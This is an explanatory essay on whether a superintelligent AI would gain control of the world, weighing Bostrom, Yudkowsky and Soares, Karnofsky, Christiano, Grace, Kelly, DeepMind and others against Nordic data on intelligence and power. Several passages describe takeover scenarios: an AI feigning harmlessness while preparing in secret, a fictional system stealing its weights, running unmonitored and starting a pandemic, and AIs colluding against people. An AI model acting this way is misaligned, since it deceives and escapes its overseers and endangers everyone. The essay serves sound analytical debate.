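# Would a superintelligent AI be godlike? The dispute over whether greater intelligence brings control of the world

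## What critics mean by a godlike AI, and which arguments rely on it

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think that a system far more intelligent than any person could take control of the world, and that nobody could stop it. Critics reply that this treats a computer program as a god. They point out that the most intelligent people alive do not rule their countries, and that humans owe most of their power to shared knowledge, institutions and cooperation, rather than to any one person's mind. Those who worry about AI respond that anyone with enough computers can copy a program, so an AI need not be a single mind, and a hundred million copies working together would have much in common with an institution.

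The supposition that greater intelligence brings control is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and a little further on that people should expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reprints both remarks. The dispute is about whether and how outstripping human powers would lead to taking control.

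In this report, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition, whatever its source. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers compare it with individuals and others with large organisations, and much of the disagreement comes from that difference. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It might be fast or slow, and led by one project or shared among many.

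A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a participant in an online reading group on the book gives his wording as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology gives such a lead depends on the period, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might give its owner no advantage today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from every counter-attack, including future ones.

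### The argument step by step

The argument that the critics attack has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will come to exceed individual humans in intelligence.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
3. The gap in intelligence will be large enough to outweigh all human numbers, wealth and organisation.
4. So a misaligned AI could take control of the world.

Bostrom argues for the link between intelligence and power by comparing species. Human brains have some capabilities that other animals' brains lack, and our species owes its dominance to them. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people might come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected soon after the book appeared, in a review that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading group. Davis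 noted that a much larger growth in brains came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far larger brain but no control over them.

The conclusion depends on a premise about the size of the intelligence gap, which writers seldom state. Even if intelligence brings power, so do money, allies, legal standing and armies, and an AI that is somewhat cleverer than its opponents may have less of all of these. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) distinguishes a quick route to takeover from a slow one. On the quick route, AI systems destroy humanity through extraordinary skill at designing technology and scheming, which they may reach by repeatedly improving themselves. On the slow route, they gather resources gradually, because resources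 come more easily to the more intelligent party. The slow route can start from a smaller gap, but it requires intelligence to keep outweighing every other advantage for as long as the contest lasts, and Grace knows of no good reason to expect that.

All this concerns what an AI could do, which is easy to confuse with what it would want to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the two by describing takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers only ability in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that join forces against humanity, and then examines whether the attack would succeed.

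Critics do not always separate the question of whether a superintelligent AI would want to control the world from whether it could. In a talk called *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recalls a brilliant room-mate who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. The example is a reason to doubt that clever beings always want to conquer things, but it doesn't show what the room-mate could have done if he had tried.

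How easily an AI could take over affects whether it would have reason to try. Grace observes that for almost any human goal, taking over the universe first would require an absurd amount of effort, and that an AI would make the same comparison, but with different amounts of effort involved. The easier a takeover becomes, the more goals would give an AI a reason to attempt it. The ability also matters even if no AI ever develops bad aims of its own, because whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this as a separate danger.

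### Three strengths of assumption

"Godlike" can mean at least three things. The strong version is an AI that can do almost anything: invent any technology it likes, foresee events in detail and talk anyone into anything. The middle version can defeat everyone else combined, whatever its other limits. The weak version can outcompete any one person or organisation, such as the best hacker, the best laboratory or the richest company.

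An AI that satisfied the strong version would also satisfy the other two, but an AI could satisfy those without satisfying the strong one. An objection to the strong version therefore may not refute the others. For example, a proof that no mind, however intelligent, can forecast the weather two months ahead would rule out omniscience, but it would not show that an AI would lose a war, because the AI's enemies could not forecast the weather either.

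The numbered argument needs the middle version, which its premise about the gap restates. The weak version is not enough by itself, since a company that could beat each of its rivals in turn would still have to deal with courts, governments and coalitions of those rivals. To argue from the weak version to takeover, a writer has to add another premise, for instance that the AI exists in enormous numbers or that people have come to depend on it.

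Some arithmetic suggests how demanding the middle version is for a single project. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid jump in ability might produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

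### Which version each argument needs

The British statistician I. J. Good gave one of the founding definitions in 1965, describing an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Taken literally, this is only part of the weak version, since Good compares the machine with one man at a time. He then reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That reasoning has a gap, because machine design is the work of a whole profession, and a machine that beats any single engineer may still fall short of all the engineers together.

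The criticism that Good assumed a godlike machine fits his rhetoric better than his definition. His best-known phrase, that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", comes close to the strong version because it holds only if the machine can take over all inventing. But he was hardly predicting conquest, since he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also said it would be the last invention only if it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

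The charge is strongest against Bostrom's book. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*: intelligence amplification, to improve itself; strategizing, to reach distant goals against opposition; social manipulation, to win support and escape confinement; hacking, to steal money and hardware; technology research, to develop weapons and surveillance; and economic productivity, to earn the money to pay for the rest. An ability counts as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Bostrom's definition therefore includes the middle version, and critics are right that he imagines an AI stronger than everyone else together.

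Bostrom describes how an AI might come to meet this definition. A "seed AI" gets better at improving itself until it drives most of its own progress. During the resulting intelligence explosion, it may acquire whichever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Almost all of this depends on the self-improvement stage, because an AI whose research skill grows slowly, or grows while others keep pace, never gets ahead of civilization as a whole.

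The charge of omnipotence, however, does not apply to Bostrom. In the same chapter he argues that an agent with present human intelligence could eventually spread through much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, internally united and free of opponents. On this view, people are held back mainly by a lack of unity and care, and an AI would want its superpowers chiefly because it has rivals.

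Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, make the bleakest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes two of their descriptions of superintelligence: an AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" and an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". The second sets a much higher bar, because an AI might beat each human individually at almost everything and still lose to eight billion people with laboratories and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that humanity would lose depends on the second description.

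Their illustration is a fictional system named Sable. It steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after that, then invents microscopic self-replicating factories that manipulate atoms and covers the Earth in power plants and solar panels. The end of the story is close to the strong version, and critics can fairly attack it. The early steps don't require a godlike AI, which also makes them easier to prevent. Kraus points out that tighter security might have stopped the theft at the AI company and the pandemic at the laboratories.

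Other writers on AI risk make weaker assumptions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers systems that make and carry out plans and that "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" which bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. An AI could qualify while being bad at other tasks, such as writing novels. Because Carlsmith selects the tasks by the power they bring, he does not have to prove that intelligence in general brings power. Calling such a system godlike would be a caricature. But he still defines it by comparison with the best humans, and someone has to explain how an advantage over individuals becomes an advantage over organisations.

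Karnofsky offers such an explanation. By defeat he literally means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which is the strongest form of the middle version. But in his main example, each AI can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. The AIs' advantage comes from their numbers, since he estimates that the first developer could run several hundred million copies. He therefore reaches the middle version without assuming that any single system is superhuman, so the objection that geniuses do not rule the world doesn't apply to his argument. He does assume that the copies would coordinate with one another against people, and he says openly that he is stipulating this. Readers who find that assumption implausible have a stronger objection to his argument than the objection that it relies on a godlike AI.

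Christiano's account is the furthest from the picture that critics attack. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) opens with the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He thinks failure will probably look different, and describes two ways it could happen.

In one story, trial-and-error training makes society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces drive down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People patch each problem for a while, until the system grows too complicated for human reasoning to correct. In the other story, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well on tests is a way to gain it. They make themselves useful and appear harmless for as long as that helps them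 gain influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once, and a war or a serious cyberattack triggers them. A general might then give an order that the automated forces ignore.

In both stories, people hand over control piece by piece because the AI systems are good at their jobs, so no AI has to defeat everyone else in a contest of strength. The weak version, combined with people's dependence on the systems, is therefore enough for both stories. Christiano concedes that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype.

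### How the objection changed

Cegłowski put the objection in religious terms in his 2016 talk. He reconstructed Bostrom's case from six premises: that thinking minds exist, that the brain is ordinary matter, that many kinds of mind are possible, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, that an AI would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself. None of the six covers the step from intelligence to power, which Cegłowski challenged with examples about animals. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian troops with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were troubling farmers in the 1930s. These examples illustrate well how little intelligence may count in a single encounter, but they are weaker evidence about lasting control, because people still decide where most cats live and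 whether they breed, and people kept control of Australia after the cull failed.

Cegłowski's more serious argument took its name from *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy about castaways. He said that writers on AI risk treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a civilization. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he argued, it would be centuries before they could make a chip. He also said that the superintelligence in these scenarios has "all the attributes of God", being omnipotent, omniscient and either benevolent or the Devil. That is a caricature of Bostrom's definition, which measures superpowers against the rest of civilization. It is a fairer comment on Bostrom's imagery, such as a passage Cegłowski quotes in which nanofactories making nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles spring up from every square metre of the globe.

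Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more systematic attempt in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium in 2017. He argued that the fear of takeover rests on five assumptions, none of which he thought had any evidence: that AI is already growing smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become general-purpose, that human intelligence can exist in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He called the last of these "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thought holds progress back. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells themselves.

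That is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to become godlike instantly. It does little to weaken the middle version, because an AI would not have to cure cancer to win a conflict. Kelly's other main point was that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Definitions like Carlsmith's avoid this problem by naming the tasks. Kelly also listed about two dozen kinds of possible mind, including one that can clone itself exactly many times, but he did not ask how much power such a mind might have.

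One of Kelly's factual claims is out of date. In 2017 he found no sign that the performance of AI, as opposed to the resources going into it, was growing exponentially, though he allowed that the chance of a singularity was greater than zero. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite evidence that performance on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years, which they take as a sign that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly with time. They add that nobody can say for certain how long this will last.

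In 2022 Grace made the objection without mockery and framed it in terms of quantities. She defined superhuman AI as systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but argued that this was the wrong thing to measure, because human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps its most gifted scientist. An entity slightly smarter than one person should therefore not be expected to out-invent a society. But she accepted that AI systems worth a million present-day civilizations probably could take over the world, though systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

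More recent critics have looked more closely at who would oppose a superintelligence. Kraus grants that it might find strategies that no human can anticipate, but maintains that "intelligence is not the same as power". He suggests that by the time one exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and that many of them might resist any single agent's bid for control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side, and that the agents might collude with one another instead. If this is where they disagree, the middle version depends partly on alignment, because "everyone else combined" includes the other AIs only if they are willing to resist the superintelligence.

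In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different challenge, describing AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues mention this view as a real possibility. Even human-level AI, on this view, might have profound effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, at a pace societies can adapt to.

### Google DeepMind's higher bar

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that takes the lone-genius objection into account. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend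 ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group, and work perhaps ten times faster or more.

They have two reasons for choosing this threshold. First, an AI might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, which would make it unclear whether to compare it with one person or a large group, so they chose a large group. Second, people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by giving the experts only 2010 technology and ten years to work. They considered but rejected a higher threshold, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would make practically no difference to its performance.

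Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years would provide at least 200,000 years of labour. By Grace's figures, the Manhattan Project took labour of the same order of magnitude, although much of it went into building and running plants. Grace complained that people who expect a slightly superhuman mind to out-invent a society are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. A system that met the DeepMind definition would make up most of that difference. The fact that the smartest person in the world does not rule it is therefore a weak objection to a system that, by definition, outperforms an entire field of research.

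Anyone who argues from such a system must also show that it will exist. Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways of getting there: scaling up AGI, changing the underlying methods, combining many agents into large collectives, and letting AI improve itself. They leave open how much various bottlenecks would slow each one. Part of the dispute therefore becomes whether and when anyone can build a superintelligence, rather than whether it would win. Doubts about building one don't answer Karnofsky or Carlsmith, though, because the systems they fear fall well below DeepMind's threshold.

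The same researchers reject the strong version. They write that an ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation set limits that no intelligence can exceed. They decline to promise that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter with tiny robots.

Their definition doesn't imply the middle version either. Companies with tens of thousands of skilled employees already exist, and none of them rules the world. An AI that could outdo any such company would easily meet the weak version, but it would still face all the other companies, as well as states with armies and the authority to switch it off. It would also face people equipped with the AI of their own day, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with people who have only the tools of 2010. They measure performance on tasks, and their paper doesn't cover how an AI would gain access to the physical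 world or what the law would let it do.

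## Whether intelligence and power are the same thing

The premise that greater intelligence brings greater power is less obvious once intelligence has to be defined. In a 2026 post, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described a conversation in which he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

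If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as the skill with abstract concepts that IQ tests and physics exams measure, Stalin ranks lower. But the link with power also weakens, because "the physicists are not running the world", as Patel puts it. He suspects that extreme power may have even less to do with this kind of intelligence than with height.

### How the argument slides between two meanings

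Either definition works if writers use it consistently. Suppose, though, that a writer cites AI's results in mathematics and programming to support the premise that AI will exceed humans in intelligence. This uses the narrow sense of the word. If the writer then links intelligence to power by saying that a more intelligent agent is better at getting what it wants, this uses the broad sense, which makes the link nearly true by definition. Both premises sound plausible, but no single definition of intelligence makes them both plausible.

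If intelligence is meant in the narrow sense, as skill at abstract reasoning, then the claim that it brings control over other people and things is empirical and needs evidence. If it is meant in the broad sense, as the ability to reach one's goals even against opposition, then greater intelligence already implies greater power, and the premise that needs evidence is that AI will be more intelligent than people. Doing well at programming wouldn't establish that AI could reach its goals when people oppose it.

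Patel thinks people make this mistake about current AI. Developers make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks correlates strongly with power. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but he thinks people confuse an AI that does so with one that is superintelligent at science and technology.

Much of what a president can do depends on the office, so a better version of the broad definition would compare minds by how far each got from the same position, with the same money, allies and legal standing. Intelligence would then be whatever the mind itself contributes. Stalin would not automatically come first, since he would have to outdo everyone else who might have started from his post in the Communist Party. This definition also makes it reasonable to expect a more intelligent agent to end up with more power,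 other things being equal, without making that true by definition. But other things are seldom equal, so the case for AI takeover still needs its premise about the size of the gap.

### Capability, authority and trust

Some critics would rather avoid the word "intelligence." Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts that have clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) divides intelligence into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is what it can bring about in the world, which also depends on what people give it access to.

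Narayanan and Kapoor trace human power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. If AI is another tool, then as it becomes more capable, it adds to the power of whoever uses it. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people to spend more and more of their work using and controlling AI systems. Grace similarly argues that an AI agent making pictures by itself would have been much faster than a human artist working in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one working in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

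In September 2025 the two published a companion guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They now emphasize a "long causal chain" between gains in AI capability and effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy a system. Narayanan describes the links in slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with built-in AI. The product then spreads from a few early users to others, who adapt to it later. He stresses the large gap between models and products. People have a chance to slow the process down or refuse at each link.

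The distinction between capability and power is sound, and keeping to it avoids confusing the two meanings of intelligence, but it does not settle who ends up with the power. In medicine, an AI system's capability gives it power only if a hospital decides to let it treat patients. But a system that is good enough at hacking can get access without permission, and one that is good enough at persuasion can get people to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will stay in control therefore depends on how good AI systems become at skills such as hacking and persuasion, and on how well people defend themselves.

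Patel emphasises authority, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who emphasise tools. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In his view, power outside games comes more from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority.

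This explains well what a president's power consists of, but not how a particular person gets the job. Stalin, a cobbler's son, had no authority until he joined a party and outmanoeuvred his rivals in it. Even if authority is the immediate source of power, skill may still determine who acquires that authority.

An AI would have to acquire authority too, and Grace thinks it would start at a disadvantage. Employers do not understand AI systems well enough to know their values or how they will behave in a given case, so they have a reason to prefer a person or a simpler tool even when the AI does the job equally well. The disadvantage would shrink if researchers found ways to verify a system's values, or if the AI became so much better at the job that employers accepted the risk.

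### How intelligent powerful people are

If abstract reasoning determined who acquires authority, the people at the top would have extraordinary test scores. Researchers can check this in Sweden because the army tested nearly every young man at about 18 for decades, and the results can be linked to what the men did later. The army scored reasoning from 1 to 9, with each step covering half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points. The middle fifth of recruits scored 5, and the top 4 per cent scored 9. Army psychologists also interviewed recruits and scored them for qualities such as emotional stability and initiative.

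Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched these records to the more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. They had test scores for the men born between 1951 and 1980. Reasoning scores rose with political rank. Candidates who failed to win a council seat scored a little above the population average, and councillors scored somewhat higher. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one Swedish man in five outscores the average member of parliament.

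Family privilege does not explain most of the gap in reasoning scores between elected politicians and the general population. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared the politicians with their own siblings, the gap was still 70 per cent as large. Something about the individuals got them elected, and test scores are a fair guide to it. But the same researchers also compared politicians with other successful Swedes in 2011, and that comparison gives less support to the idea that the cleverest people govern.

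| Group | Reasoning score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Political scientists score higher than members of parliament on reasoning but much lower on leadership. Mayors score a little below members of parliament on both, although Dal Bó and colleagues say that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's gross domestic product. Doctors are hard to fit into any simple theory, because they have by far the highest reasoning scores and about the same leadership scores as politicians, yet they do not govern Sweden. Presumably most of them never wanted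 to. Gaining power depends partly on wanting it, which neither test measures directly.

The results for business are similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the army's records on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. In companies with at least 10 billion kronor in assets (about 1.3 billion dollars), the median chief executive had outscored 83 per cent of the population in reasoning and 92 per cent in the psychologists' interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. So Patel's guess about height looks wrong for Swedish business, where reasoning counts for more. But he was talking about extreme power, and nobody has test scores for enough heads of state to check his guess there.

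Adams and colleagues also calculated each trait's weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive. The interview score has a weight of 58 per cent, reasoning 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. On the combined score, the median chief executive of a large company ranks in the top 5 per cent of men, but more than 60,000 other Swedish men rank higher. Even among men who had chosen careers in corporate management, more than 100 scored higher than the median large-company chief for every one who ran a large company.

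The gap in pay was even larger, and heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population. After Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits, the company heads still earned 9.7 times as much. On the logarithmic scale that economists use for pay, the traits accounted for about a tenth of the premium. Founders scored slightly lower on the traits than the chief executives of companies not owned by families.

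### Whether ability stops mattering near the top

Researchers disagree about how cognitive ability relates to pay among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's test of cognitive ability. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. In announcing the result, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck and social background probably play a major role at the top, and cautioned that the data covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills. Linköping University (2023) added that differences in prestige between professions such as medicine, law and politics are unrelated to cognitive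 ability.

The economist Marko Terviö did not find the same plateau in Finland. His preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), compared Finnish men's army test scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. The two countries looked very similar up to the top tenth of earners, but above that the Finnish line grew steeper while the Swedish one went flat. Terviö called the reason "a mystery". With Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, he later found the steeper pattern in Norway too, using records on more than 350,000 men from each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their abstract.

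Evidence from two of the three countries supports the view that ability keeps rising with earnings. The disagreement matters less for the argument about AI than it may seem, because the studies roughly agree on how able top earners are. Swedish top earners average one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners in Finland and Norway average one standard deviation above the median earner. In all three countries, the best-paid people fall short of the intellectual elite that a theory of power through intelligence would predict.

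Intelligence may still have been useful to those who had it. In Terviö's data, 29 per cent of men in the top 1 per cent of earners had the highest possible test score. The test's designers meant only 4 per cent of recruits to get that score, so even if the true share had crept up over the years, top scorers were several times more likely than other men to reach the top 1 per cent. A critic can still point out that 71 per cent of these top earners did not have the highest score. Very high scores are rare, so most successful people will lack them even if each person who has one enjoys a large advantage.

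Critics who observe that geniuses do not run the world are describing the people at the top, while the argument about AI concerns what happens to an agent when its intelligence increases. Terviö also examined this second question, by grouping men by test score and comparing their average earnings. Earnings rose with ability across the whole range, and a little faster near the top. A reader commenting under Patel's post asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. That seems unlikely, since people with the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners in Finland and Norway.

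The advantage is still modest in absolute terms. Grace cites estimates that an American with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than one of average intelligence. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become rich and famous through mental ability, such as comedians and novelists, do so by displaying it. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often. One might expect the opposite if intelligence were so useful for strategy, though she allows that the pattern could simply reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few winners.

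### Whether people differ too little to tell

Defenders of the AI argument reply to all these figures that human beings are much alike, and that comparing slightly different brains cannot show what a very large difference would do. Height might correlate only weakly with success in a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall, but that would not tell us how a player ten metres tall would perform.

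The Swedish data do have this limitation, because the army gave a 9 to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 126. A bright law student and a great mathematician would both get a 9. Studies that use this scale can show how average people differ from clever ones, but they contain almost no information about genius, let alone intelligence beyond it.

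Predictions about minds far above the measured range of intelligence depend heavily on how one extrapolates. Dal Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 between reasoning and an earnings score, which compares each person's income with that of people of similar age, education, industry and place. If the relationship is a straight line, someone *z* standard deviations above average in reasoning should on average be 0.17 × *z* standard deviations above average in earnings score. A mind 10 standard deviations above average, with a notional IQ of 250, would then be expected to have an earnings score 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. That is just inside the top 5 per cent, which implies a comfortable income but falls far short of control of the world.

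The estimate is too low in one respect, because the earnings score leaves out whatever intelligence contributes by helping people get a degree or enter a better-paid industry. The bigger problem is that the estimate extends a straight line far beyond the human range. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 250 has no settled meaning. A mind that far from the human range might be able to do things no person can do, or the returns to intelligence could shrink as the gap grows. A correlation among army recruits can't settle which is more likely. This weakens the critics' use of the evidence, but it doesn't give defenders any evidence that large gaps in intelligence bring large power.

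Grace rejects the reply's premise that the human range is narrow. Her example is chess, where a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten points in every eleven games. She puts the best and worst human players about 2,000 Elo points apart. Amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random moves, according to guesses she found on a chess website. So the range among human players is comparable with the whole range below them. By her account, computers also took decades to cross the human range, playing like amateurs in the 1950s and reaching the world champion's level only in 1997.

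This is a good answer to the claim that people are practically identical. It is a weaker answer to the worry about superintelligence, because Grace compares the human range with lower levels of ability, and the worry is about higher ones. People could differ greatly in chess or political skill and still all be far from the best possible performance. How far it is possible to surpass the best humans varies by task, and Grace says this is an open question, though she guesses the answer is a lot.

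### Charm and judgement as mental skills

Another reply is that IQ tests predict power poorly because they miss some abilities of the mind, such as charm, persuasion and a feel for what rivals will do. On this view, a politician who has these in abundance is intelligent in a way that no test of reasoning measures, and an AI might have them too. Patel concedes that a digital mind could embody whatever skills and drives Trump has.

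The Swedish figures fit this reply fairly well. In Adams and colleagues' weighting, the psychologists' interview counts for nearly twice as much as reasoning. The interviewers looked for recruits who were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable, independent and willing to take responsibility. None of these traits requires a human body, except perhaps being outgoing in person. But reasoning, interview score and height together explain only a small part of who reaches the top and what they earn. The rest could be luck, connections and timing, or mental skills that an interview with an 18-year-old is too crude to detect. Adams and colleagues conclude that the skills that make a chief executive are not easy to measure.

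But if intelligence includes charm and political judgement, defenders' premise that AI will exceed humans in intelligence has to cover those skills too, and results in science or programming are poor evidence for that. Bostrom and Carlsmith accept this and explicitly name social and strategic skills, so Patel's puzzle is a weak objection to their versions. It is a stronger one against anyone who infers those skills from a general rise in intelligence.

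Even an AI with a great politician's skills might not get a politician's results, because people respond to who is speaking as well as to what is said. Grace imagines AI systems that own no property, cast no votes and meet with suspicion everywhere, but speak very persuasively. They make moving claims to be an oppressed minority, which constantly tempt people to hand them power. In her story, widespread public understanding of their aims is the main thing that holds them back. Persuasive skill does bring power in this case, but the audience limits how much, and an AI that could hide its aims would gain more.

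### Individuals and nations

The strongest evidence that intelligence brings power may come from groups. Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. The explanation offered is that clever people keep only a small part of the benefit of their intelligence, and the rest goes to others around them. Smarter societies, on this view, save and cooperate more, and can coordinate well enough to build space shuttles and semiconductors.

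Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, the English engineer who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. His intelligence brought him no power, but having a great many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. If this is right, studies of individual earnings miss most of the effects of intelligence.

Part of the contrast between people and nations comes from averaging. One person's income depends heavily on luck, but most of that luck cancels out in an average over millions of people. IQ and income therefore tend to correlate more strongly across nations than across individuals, even if nobody's intelligence benefits anyone else. To demonstrate a spillover, Jones has to show that an extra point of average IQ raises a nation's income by more than an extra point raises the income of the person who has it.

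The national scores are much less reliable than the Nordic army records. Many are based on compilations by the psychologist Richard Lynn. Critics object that he relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and filled in figures for others from their neighbours. They also point out that wealth can raise test scores by paying for schools, food and medicine. Average scores can also change quickly. Terviö reports that the mean score on the Finnish army's nine-point scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for men born about 13 years later, just before the army reset the scale. That is a rise of about six IQ points, far too fast for a change in inherited ability. A country's score therefore partly reflects the conditions its people grew up in, and some of Jones's correlation may exist because prosperity raises scores.

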